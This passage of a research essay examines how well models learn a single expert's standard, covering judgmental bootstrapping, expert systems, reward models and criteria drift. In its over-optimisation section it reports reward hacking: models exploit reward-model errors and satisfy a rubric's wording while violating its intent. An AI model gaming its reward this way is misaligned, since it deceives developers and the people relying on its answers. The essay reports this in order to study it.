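Blinding can't be complete because the physician can see whether the list is there, but the developer can hide the purpose of the test and which model wrote each answer. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports a second series of statin trials, in which each patient received four monthly bottles of statins, four of placebos and four that were empty. The empty bottles helped to separate the aches that people have anyway from those that come from taking any pill at all, known as the nocebo effect. A physician who expects AI answers to be dangerous might similarly find danger in any answer labelled as AI. The developer could test for this by putting the label on some answers written by the physician's colleagues.

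Showing the physician some of the same answers again, unchanged, measures the physician's inconsistency, and repeating a few every month shows whether the physician's standard is drifting. These checks need only one expert, but they cannot show whether the physician is unusually severe or whether colleagues would value the list of bleeding signs as much, because that requires comparison with other people.

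A second physician who grades some of the same answers can reveal a large difference between the two, but two people are too few to estimate reliably how much physicians in general differ. A variance calculated from two people has one degree of freedom, so even if each person's severity were known perfectly, the variance's 95% confidence interval would run from about a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it.

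## When a model of one expert does better than the expert

A developer who collects more judgements from one physician learns little about other physicians, but can use those judgements to build a model that is more accurate than the physician. Researchers have often found that a simple formula fitted to one person's judgements predicts the truth better than that person does, even though the fitting uses no information about the truth. This finding is the strongest support for learning from a single expert.

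Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping. Suppose that a physician has scored 200 answers about medicines. An assistant records several features of each answer, such as whether it names the main danger, whether the dose is right and how many words it contains. Linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the physician's scores:

predicted score = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

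Each *x* is a feature, each *b* is the weight the physician appears to give it, and *a* is a constant. The formula can then score new answers in place of the physician. It always gives the same score to answers with the same features, while the physician might give one of them a lower score after a long clinic. Fitting one set of weights to 200 scores averages out much of this inconsistency.

The formula also loses some of the physician's insights. A physician may notice that a short answer is fine for a simple question but dangerous for a complicated one, which a weighted sum of these features can't represent. The formula will be more accurate than the physician only if removing the physician's inconsistency improves accuracy more than losing such insights reduces it.

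### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. People can't see the truth directly, so they infer it from cues such as symptoms or test scores. Later researchers turned this idea into an equation, which Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used to compare judges with models of themselves:

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

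The equation involves two linear formulas that use the same cues. One predicts the truth as well as any linear formula can, and the other predicts the judge's ratings. Every term in the equation is a correlation.

| Term | What it measures | Typical judge in Goldberg's study |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | The judge's accuracy: how closely the ratings follow the truth | 0.28 |
| *R*ₑ | How closely the best linear formula follows the truth | 0.46 |
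| *R*ₛ | How closely a linear formula follows the judge's ratings | 0.77 |
| *G* | How well the judge's formula matches the best one | 0.68 |
| *C* | How far the truth and the judge's ratings agree on what their formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 |

The first product in the equation, 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24, is the accuracy the judge gets from weighing the cues. The second, 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05, is the accuracy the judge gets from valid patterns that a weighted sum misses. They add up to 0.29 rather than 0.28 because the figures in the table are rounded averages over many judges.

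If the formula replaces the judge, *R*ₛ becomes 1, because a formula predicts itself perfectly, and the second product becomes zero. The model's accuracy is therefore

*G* · *R*ₑ = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31

Perfect consistency adds about 0.07 to the typical judge's accuracy, and losing the other patterns takes away about 0.05. The net gain, calculated from the unrounded figures, is nearly 0.03.

Researchers often call *R*ₛ the judge's consistency, which is slightly misleading. A judge who always followed a complicated rule would also have a low *R*ₛ, because a weighted sum would predict the ratings badly.

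### 29 psychologists and 861 patients

Goldberg's data came from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had collected test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each profile had 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Clinicians had diagnosed every patient as either clearly psychotic (out of touch with reality) or clearly neurotic (an old term for emotionally disturbed but still in touch with reality). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, who saw only the profiles, rated each one on a scale from least to most psychotic. Many clinicians believed that the meaning of one score depended on the others, so this task should have put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

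Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, and in 86% of cases the formula was more accurate than the psychologist. The same was true when he fitted the formulas to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half. When he used only a tenth of the profiles, about 86 patients, the formulas still beat 72% of the psychologists on the remaining nine-tenths. A developer could therefore get some benefit from the judgements one expert could give in a day or two.

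The gains were small, however, compared with the differences between psychologists.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

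Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings raised accuracy by 0.07, more than twice as much as modelling a typical psychologist did. Modelling the average did not help further (0.33, against 0.35 for the average itself), because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

The most accurate model, which was of the psychologist who ranked third in accuracy, would have done better than the whole group. But Goldberg could identify that psychologist only because he had the diagnoses, and the most accurate psychologist changed from one hospital's patients to another's. He found no reliable sign that would identify the best judge without the diagnoses. How well a formula predicted a psychologist's ratings was unrelated to accuracy. Models of psychologists who resembled the group average were about as accurate as the average, while models of those who differed from it were either much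 better or much worse.

So a developer without outcome data takes a risk by modelling an unusual expert. For cases where experts' time is scarce, Goldberg advised modelling either the group average or the expert closest to it. Finding that expert requires ratings from the others.

### Smaller gains for real experts

Later studies confirmed that models of judges usually do better than the judges. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task settings in 78 papers and found an average accuracy of 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the judges. Many of these settings were laboratory tasks in which an experimenter supplied every cue.

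Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, considered only tasks that resembled real decisions, such as predicting bankruptcies or violence by psychiatric patients. The models did better on 42 of the 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The average gain was 0.03 for experts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10, and 0.12 for novices. The two groups' confidence intervals overlap, and Kaufmann and Wittmann do not claim clear evidence that expertise makes a difference.

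But there is a plausible reason for experts to gain less. In Karelaia and Hogarth's combined data, *C* averaged 0.17 in settings with experts and 0.03 in settings with novices. Experts apparently drew more on valid information that the formulas left out. The formulas' advantage was also smaller when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. A physician who reads a draft answer has to do this, because the draft doesn't list its dangers.

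The preregistered experiment in *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits this pattern. In it, 1,440 people recruited online estimated the average high temperature in cities around the world for each month of the year. Bootstrapping improved accuracy most in the hardest condition, which used cities in the southern hemisphere. The American participants probably knew least about these cities, and some may have forgotten that the seasons are reversed there. The experiment is good evidence that the method works for people with shaky knowledge, but it doesn't test how well the method works for specialists.

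Camerer (1981) concluded in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that the method improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Modelling an average expert can produce outstanding judgements only if the expert's usual way of weighing cues is already much better than their individual judgements suggest.

### Random weights did as well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes first thought that bootstrapping worked because a formula extracts an expert's valid principles from erratic behaviour. In a talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), he said he had been wrong. He had asked an assistant to build formulas with random weights, after coding every cue so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome. If experts knew much about how to weight the cues, the models of experts should have easily beaten these random formulas.

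The table gives the average accuracies from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). Each figure for random weights is an average over 10,000 formulas. Equal weighting means putting the cues on a common scale and adding them up.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
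| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

On three of the five tasks, random weights did better than the weights inferred from people's judgements, and on Goldberg's task they were almost as good. Equal weights did best on all five tasks. Only five of Goldberg's 29 psychologists were more accurate than a formula that gave every score the same weight.

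Weights matter so little because formulas with quite different weights often produce similar rankings. Suppose one formula is *X* + 2*Y* and another is 2*X* + *Y*, where *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated cues, each with a variance of 1. The covariance of the two totals is 2 + 2 = 4 and each total has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so they correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. If *X* and *Y* tend to rise together, as grades and test scores do, the correlation is higher. An expert who knows whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction will therefore come close to the best formula even with poor weights, and so will a formula with random weights and the correct signs.

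Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test on real hiring decisions. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, rating each on seven qualities, including leadership, communication and motivation, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven and checked which of the two better predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance. In one version, they used a single set of random weights for all candidates. In another, they drew new random weights for each candidate to imitate a judge with no consistency.

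| Sample | Candidates | Psychologists' overall ratings | Same random weights for all | New random weights for each | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company | 231 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Food retailer, 1980s | 195 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Food retailer, 1990s | 421 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Of 10,000 sets of random weights, each applied to every candidate, 77% beat the psychologists at the financial company and 100% beat them in both samples from the retailer. At the retailer, the psychologists' overall ratings were about as accurate as ratings made with weights that changed at random from one candidate to the next.

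This is a serious problem for the idea that a model of an expert captures the expert's wisdom. If almost any fixed weights would do as well, a developer who models a physician may gain only the consistency of a formula.

### What the expert still contributes

Random weights worked only because somebody had already chosen good cues and knew their direction. If the computer had also picked each cue's direction at random, the formulas would have had an average accuracy of zero. Dawes accepted this and argued that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it.

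His best example is a study of patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each one and rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression fitted to the survival data did predict it from the features the same doctors had recorded. The doctors could see what mattered in the tissue but could not combine it into a useful overall rating.

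The formulas in the hiring study relied on the same kind of expertise, because the seven ratings that Yu and Kuncel weighted at random came from the psychologists' assessments. The study also provides little evidence of how consistent any one psychologist was. Each sample pooled the ratings of 23 to 30 assessors, because most had seen too few candidates for their ratings to be analysed separately. If one assessor cared most about leadership and another about motivation, their pooled ratings would look inconsistent even if each had followed a fixed rule perfectly.

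The laboratory experiment with ellipses is another reason not to dismiss experts' weights. Participants had judged 180 ellipses a day for 11 days and learned the correct value after each judgement. Models of these participants reached 0.89, compared with 0.84 for models with random weights. People can therefore learn useful weights when the task is regular and feedback is prompt, as Kahneman and Klein would expect.

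These results are a reason for developers to ask an expert for more than an overall score. A marking scheme that counts how many criteria an answer meets is an equal-weight formula, for which the expert chooses the criteria and judges whether the answer meets each one. If Dawes is right, a physician who lists six things that make an answer safe and checks each answer for them may produce better training data than one who gives each answer a mark out of ten.

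But an equal-weight formula needs each cue to count the same way in every case, and many features of an open-ended answer don't. Extra length improves an answer only when the question is complicated enough to need it. Advice to call an ambulance is essential for someone with crushing chest pain but inappropriate for someone with a sore knee. A rare fact can also override all the other cues. Meehl called such a fact a "broken leg" cue. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) gives the example of a formula based on past races, which might favour a horse that anyone at the track can see is lame. Warfarin is a similar cue in the ibuprofen question.

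Experts don't always use such exceptions well. Yu and Kuncel point out that broken legs are rare by definition and that people tend to see them where there are none, so over many cases the mistaken exceptions can outweigh the justified ones. This argument is stronger for hiring, where wrongly rejecting a candidate and wrongly accepting one may do about equal harm, than for medicine, where one missed drug interaction can kill.

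### Consistent errors survive

Modelling an expert removes errors that vary from one occasion to the next, but the regression retains any error the expert makes every time. In the lens model equation, replacing the expert with a formula raises consistency (*R*ₛ) to 1 but does not change the match between the expert's rule and the best one (*G*).

In the earliest known example, which Hughes reported in 1917, experienced judges rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop, and they largely agreed with one another. A formula fitted to a typical judge's ratings matched them closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. According to Armstrong, the formula showed that the judges gave too much weight to the length of the ear.

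Armstrong also describes 15 psychiatrists who predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness barely correlated with actual assaults (−0.03). A model of these psychiatrists would have kept the same mistaken link between suspiciousness and violence. The models did worse than the people in only one of the 11 studies he reviewed, in which interviewers rated Israeli conscripts on their likely success in the army. The models' predictions correlated 0.216 with later disciplinary problems, and the interviewers' ratings correlated 0.230. Armstrong suggests that the interviewers valued independence, which had little to do with discipline, and that the models gave independence more consistent weight than the interviewers did.

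Inconsistency can even protect people from an expert's bad rule. Armstrong notes that journal reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings, so researchers who have one stand a better chance if the reviewers are unreliable. A physician who wrongly believes that a safe drug is dangerous may still approve some good answers about it when busy, but a perfectly consistent model of that physician would reject them all.

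The expert's personal standard carries over to the model in the same way. If a physician marks every answer a point too low, the constant *a* in the formula will also be a point too low. Goldberg's study could not reveal this kind of error, because he measured accuracy with correlations, which overall harshness does not affect, and the psychologists had to spread their ratings over the scale in fixed proportions. His results concern how well a model ranks cases and provide no evidence that it puts the cut-off between safe and dangerous in the right place.

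A formula with a few weights at least makes errors easier to find. An expert can look at the weight on ear length or suspiciousness and ask whether it makes sense, but nobody can read a neural network's billions of weights that way.

### What a neural network might copy

In 1972 Dawes recalled a condition of his original explanation, that a model filters out an expert's lapses only if they are unrelated to the variables in the model. Goldberg's formulas used 11 numbers, so anything else that affected a psychologist, such as boredom or the previous patient's profile, could enter the weights only by chance. A reward model, however, takes every word of an answer as input. If the physician dislikes bulleted lists, a formula without a variable for lists will treat most of that dislike as noise, but a reward model can learn it as easily as it learns the danger of ibuprofen.

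A large network can also fit individual verdicts too closely. When a tired physician fails a good answer, a formula with 11 weights can't make an exception for that one case, so the other verdicts outweigh the mistake. A network with enough weights can reproduce the mistake and repeat it on similar answers. Developers try to prevent this by stopping training early and testing on held-back cases. But if the same expert judged those cases, the test won't expose a consistent bias, such as a dislike of lists, because a model that has learned the bias will match the expert's verdicts.

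This flexibility also helps, because a network can learn that ibuprofen is acceptable for most people but dangerous for someone on warfarin, or that long answers suit only some questions. A linear formula discards such patterns, which the term *C* measures. A network that kept them and still averaged out the expert's inconsistency would gain more than any of Goldberg's formulas did.

Machine-learning studies show that models can outperform the people they imitate, but these studies mostly concern groups of people. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict whether judges would release defendants before trial. The predicted decisions were better than the real ones, apparently because judges treated noise as a signal. However, the algorithm learned from many judges, so it averaged out differences between them as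 well as each judge's inconsistency.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on records of chess games. It sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which makes the network nearly always choose the move it considers most probable. If players blunder in different ways but most of them find the good move, the most probable move is the good one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states explicitly that this requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated.

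With a single expert, the most probable verdict is the one that expert usually gives. The expert's most important errors are correlated because they come from the same beliefs. Suppose a physician grades answers on ten equally common subjects. The physician is right 90% of the time on eight of them, but only 30% of the time on the other two because of an outdated belief. The physician's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. A model that always gives the physician's usual verdict would be right every time on the first eight subjects and wrong every time on the other two, so its overall accuracy would be 80%. The model is more accurate on average, but its accuracy on the two subjects affected by the outdated belief is 0%, compared with the physician's 30%.

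A direct test for language models would be to train one on a single specialist's verdicts, then compare the model's verdicts and the specialist's with what later happened to patients. The chess and bail studies make it likely that such a model could remove some of the specialist's inconsistency, but they can't show how much of the specialist's idiosyncrasy would remain.

### Programs built on one specialist

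In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to copy specialists more directly by building expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down, often after long interviews with one specialist. The best-known medical example was INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh, which relied mainly on the knowledge of Jack Myers, an eminent specialist in internal medicine. For each of more than 500 diseases, Myers and his colleagues listed the associated symptoms and test results, then rated how strongly each one suggested the disease and how often patients with the disease had it.

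In 1982 the developers published a test of INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program identified 25 of the diagnoses, the doctors who had treated the patients identified 28, and the specialists who discussed the cases at hospital conferences identified 35. This was impressive for the time, but the developers did not consider the program reliable enough for use with patients. They reused its knowledge base for Quick Medical Reference, which gave doctors information and suggestions but left the diagnosis to them. Many more physicians contributed to the new program.

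PUFF, a much narrower system, was more successful in practice. It interpreted breathing tests using rules from Robert Fallat, a lung specialist in San Francisco, and his hospital adopted it for routine reports. Fallat only had to supply rules for one family of tests and could check the program's reports as part of his ordinary work, while Myers had to keep up with all of internal medicine.

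## How well language models learn one expert's standard

An expert system contains only what the specialist could put into words. A language model can also learn from the specialist's verdicts on examples, so it might pick up parts of a standard that the specialist can't state. This is the second of the four premises. The most successful attempt so far used another AI model as the expert, and attempts to imitate people have been less successful.

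### Nine experts and one small model

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to reproduce the judgement of three language-technology researchers and six IT professionals. These nine experts had scored machine-written business proposals, each based on a patent, for technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, customer need, market size and competitive advantage. Lin and colleagues fitted Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to each expert separately, using only a few of that expert's scores. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

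They compared four methods. The first gave the model the proposal and a definition of the quality to score, with no information about the expert. The second added some of the expert's scored examples to the prompt, and the third fine-tuned the model on them. The fourth was model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights, usually to update single facts. The researchers used it to insert the expert's way of scoring and a description of the expert's professional background. The last column of the table shows the results of adding the expert's own account of the criteria.

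| Expert | No examples | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuning | Editing | Editing with stated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | 35.8% |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% | 29.0% |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% | 19.3% |
| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% | 27.4% |
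| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% | 34.3% |

Fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy, at 33%, but no method was best for every expert. Even with the best method for each expert, accuracy ranged from 23% for expert E to 46% for expert D. Lin and colleagues think an expert is easier to imitate when their scores are already close to the model's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model matched expert D best even though its scores were initially far from D's.

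Some of these figures are so low that they must reflect a systematic mismatch. Random guesses on a ten-point scale would match an expert 10% of the time, yet the untrained model matched expert C only 2% of the time. It may have given much higher scores than C did. If so, a few examples could raise accuracy a good deal by teaching the model how harshly the expert scores, without teaching it what the expert looks for in a proposal. This would fit the finding that a single edit raised average accuracy from 16% to 22%, while further edits never raised it above about 25%.

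The experts were also inconsistent. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. If this variation is random, even a perfect model of an expert, which always gives that expert's most likely score, could match a given set of scores at most about 61% of the time (the square root of 0.375). Fine-tuning's 46% for expert D looks better against that limit. But the published shares from the rescoring are all multiples of an eighth, so the sample may have been very small. Inconsistency can't explain the model's larger errors, because the experts' second scores were never more than one point from their first, whereas the edited model missed by two or more points 42% of the time.

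Accuracy differed even more between qualities than between experts. Averaged across experts and numbers of edits, it was 33% to 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but 4% to 10% for innovativeness, customer need and competitive advantage. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can judge the first three qualities from the proposal's text, while judging the other three requires outside knowledge or value judgements. Market size fits this explanation poorly, since judging it also requires outside knowledge.

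### Why stated criteria did not help

Adding an expert's stated criteria lowered the edited model's accuracy for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one, and raised it slightly for another. With the expert's explanations of example scores added, accuracy was still lower for seven experts than with the background description alone.

Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge. This would explain why the criteria failed to help, but it is less clear why an incomplete description would do harm. The second is rationalisation. The experts stated their criteria after scoring, so they may have described how one ought to judge proposals instead of how they had judged these. Training a model on an inaccurate account could make its predictions worse.

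An experiment could help separate these explanations from a failure of the model. The researchers could give the written criteria to a colleague of the expert and ask the colleague to predict the scores. If the colleague did well, that would show the criteria contain useful information the model failed to use.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the model. It tested whether AI judges respond to the meaning of a criterion by reversing the criterion and leaving the conversation and answer unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 17% of cases in a test with Gemma and 32% in one with Llama. If a criterion's meaning has so little effect on a model's verdict, adding a better criterion may only add distracting text. Lin and colleagues warn that larger models could behave differently, and Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than the models companies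 now deploy.

The fall in accuracy may also be smaller than it appears. The percentages look like fractions of small test sets (2.33% is 1 in 43, for example). If they are, the model made one to three fewer correct predictions with the criteria for six of the seven experts, and eight fewer for expert G. This is decent evidence that stated criteria did not help a small edited model, but weak evidence that they generally do harm. The researchers also didn't test the more usual method of putting the criteria in the prompt.

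### Training against a copy of the expert

Ye and Benton had more success by keeping the expert involved throughout training. The version of their method that puts guidance into the reward model's instructions works as follows:

1. The main model writes new answers, and the expert criticises and scores a sample of them.
2. A strong model compares the expert's assessments with the reward model's and writes several possible marking guides. The developers keep the guides that bring the reward model closest to the expert.
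3. The main model trains against the reward model for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores about 100 fresh answers.
5. If the expert's scores have held up, training continues from step 3. If they have clearly fallen, the process returns to step 1 and the developers update the reward model.

The fine-tuning version skips the regular checks. It trains the reward model on the expert's full critiques, then collects new critiques every few hundred steps.

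Ye and Benton tried both versions on two main models, Qwen3-8B for short stories and the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 for research plans. They first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method that needed fewer assessments recovered.

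| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with the expert's grading instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Repeatedly updated marking guides | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, smaller batches | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques, larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

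The marking guides helped the weaker model, but Haiku 4.5 did no better with them than with the original instructions. Even for stories, nearly all the benefit came from the first guide. Still, written criteria helped in one of the two settings, unlike in the study by Lin and colleagues. One possible reason is that the guides' writer could see ten graded examples, including the reward model's mistakes, while Lin's experts described their standards from memory. A developer might therefore get better criteria by showing an expert some cases the model misjudged and asking what it missed.

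The reward model trained only on scores failed soon after every update, even though it received as many assessments as the larger batches provided. After each update, it agreed closely with the expert on the stories the main model was then writing, but the agreement faded as training changed the stories. This is probably because a reward model trained only on scores can learn a wrong explanation that fits the current batch, whereas a critique rules out most of the wrong explanations.

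The reward models trained on critiques wrote an assessment before giving a score, while the score-only model gave a score immediately. Some of the critique-trained models' advantage may therefore come from reasoning before scoring.

Research with human feedback supports the same conclusion. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four people to choose between pairs of answers, mark the passages they liked or disliked, and give reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time and was trained to favor each revision over the version before it. Human judges rated the resulting model 169 Elo points above one trained on the choices alone, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons, though the confidence interval was wide, from 4 to 247 points. The extra feedback took only 9% more time, because people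 had to read both answers closely anyway. However, the annotators showed almost no agreement on exactly which passages to mark, so a model trained on one person's marks would learn to avoid the faults that person happened to notice.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained language models on written corrections without a reward model (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*). They compared the probability that a model gave each word of its answer before and after it received the user's complaint, then trained it towards the second set of probabilities. This slightly improved several models on general tests, but they tested adaptation to individuals only with simulated users.

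Ye and Benton's expert, however, was a stronger AI model rather than a person (Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for research plans). Opus 4.1's repeated scores for the same story varied by only four or five points out of 100, and its instructions never changed, so the study doesn't test whether the method works when a human expert is inconsistent. In the research-plan task, the expert and the model learning from it were also from the same model family, so they may have shared tendencies that made imitation easier.

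### How optimisation magnifies errors

Suppose a reward model matches a physician's judgment on 99% of draft answers. The other 1% contain very long lists of warnings, which the physician dislikes but the reward model scores above all other drafts. If the developer takes one draft at random, there is a 1% chance of getting a bad list. If the developer generates 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest reward, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 drafts it is over 99%. The reward model is equally accurate in each case, but keeping the highest-scoring draft makes its errors more likely to be chosen as the number of drafts grows.

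Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it keeps making highly rewarded answers more probable. At first the answers improve by both the physician's standard and the reward model's. Later the reward keeps rising while the physician's opinion of the answers levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually study this with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They train a smaller reward model on the gold model's preferences and track both models' scores as the language model trains.

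In an extreme legal example, *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on a reward that measured surface features of its answers. The reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while a separate measure of whether the reasoning was right stayed near zero. A reward model trained on a lawyer's verdicts would normally be much better, but it could still favour such features if the lawyer's favourite answers happened to share them.

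How far training can safely go depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model's answers from the original ones. When *K* is small, more training helps. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement, and more training risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

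With a thousand comparisons, a developer with one expert may be able to get about 70% of the gain that a million would support, because going from a thousand to a million only doubles the logarithm and so raises the achievable gain by 41%. Random inconsistency in the judge's choices can make the gain smaller, but it does not change the general form of the law. However, the gold model's opinion is correct by definition in these experiments. When the judge is a person, some of the measured gain may come from learning that person's idiosyncrasies.

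Fresh feedback helps because it covers the kinds of answers that the reward model now scores too highly. Ye and Benton showed this by restarting training from scratch with reward models from different rounds. Those from the second and third rounds produced the full improvement, but the first-round reward model, trained only on the untrained model's answers, did not. An expert who corrects only one large batch at the start is therefore giving feedback on answers that the model will soon stop producing. Later rounds add less, however. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), improvement began to level off after three rounds.

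Unlimited training would not be safe even with an exact copy of the expert. When Ye and Benton trained their models directly on the expert's scores for too long, the outputs collapsed into a narrow range. They had to choose a stopping point by hand. A physician who likes one way of explaining a drug interaction may welcome it in ten answers but not want it in every answer.

### Experts who change their criteria while grading

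Updating a reward model is harder if the expert's standard is changing too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw standards change as nine practitioners built automated checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered many of their criteria only by grading. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

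Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned twice failing an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Grading this way makes the grades look more reliable, but the model then learns a standard the person no longer holds.

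Drift can be a sign of learning, as when a physician realises after 50 answers that the model never asks about kidney disease. But the participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may just have got used to the model's failures. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people who had already written criteria, including domain experts, tended to add points about formatting and readability once they saw outputs. It was similarly unclear whether they had discovered something important or were reacting to those particular examples. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators grew more familiar with their criteria over the first two rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate, and longer reference lists made answers seem more credible to them.

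More recent work has measured how much people's judgments change, though mostly with ordinary annotators. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Most of the changes were small. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a larger change, in which one person scored the same answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

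A reward model can average out random changes in an expert's grading, as the linear models of judges did, but averaging over a drift in the expert's criteria can produce a standard the expert never held. If a physician fails answers without an emergency number in January and passes them in March, a reward model trained on both months may learn to penalise the omission about half as much as the physician did in January. To avoid this, the developer can record the date of each correction and ask the physician to regrade some early answers once the criteria have settled. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for building scoring rules from examples, adds that the expert should compare answers across score levels. The failed answers alone won't show which of their features are also common among the answers that passed.

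The effect of a criterion can also change while its wording and the expert stay the same. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that models in training can learn to satisfy a criterion's wording while violating its intent. For example, a physician who asks for "a clear warning about bleeding" might approve of the first answers that include one, then find a month later that the model adds the same warning to answers about vitamin C.

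### Teaching assistants and a feedback model

The best field evidence that a model can learn from professionals' everyday choices comes from a university course in probability. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, gave teaching assistants two AI-written comments on each student's work. The teaching assistants could send one, edit one or write their own. After each assignment, the researchers used these decisions to train Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation, treating whatever a teaching assistant sent as better than the suggestions they rejected. Each round of training used about 1,400 examples on average.

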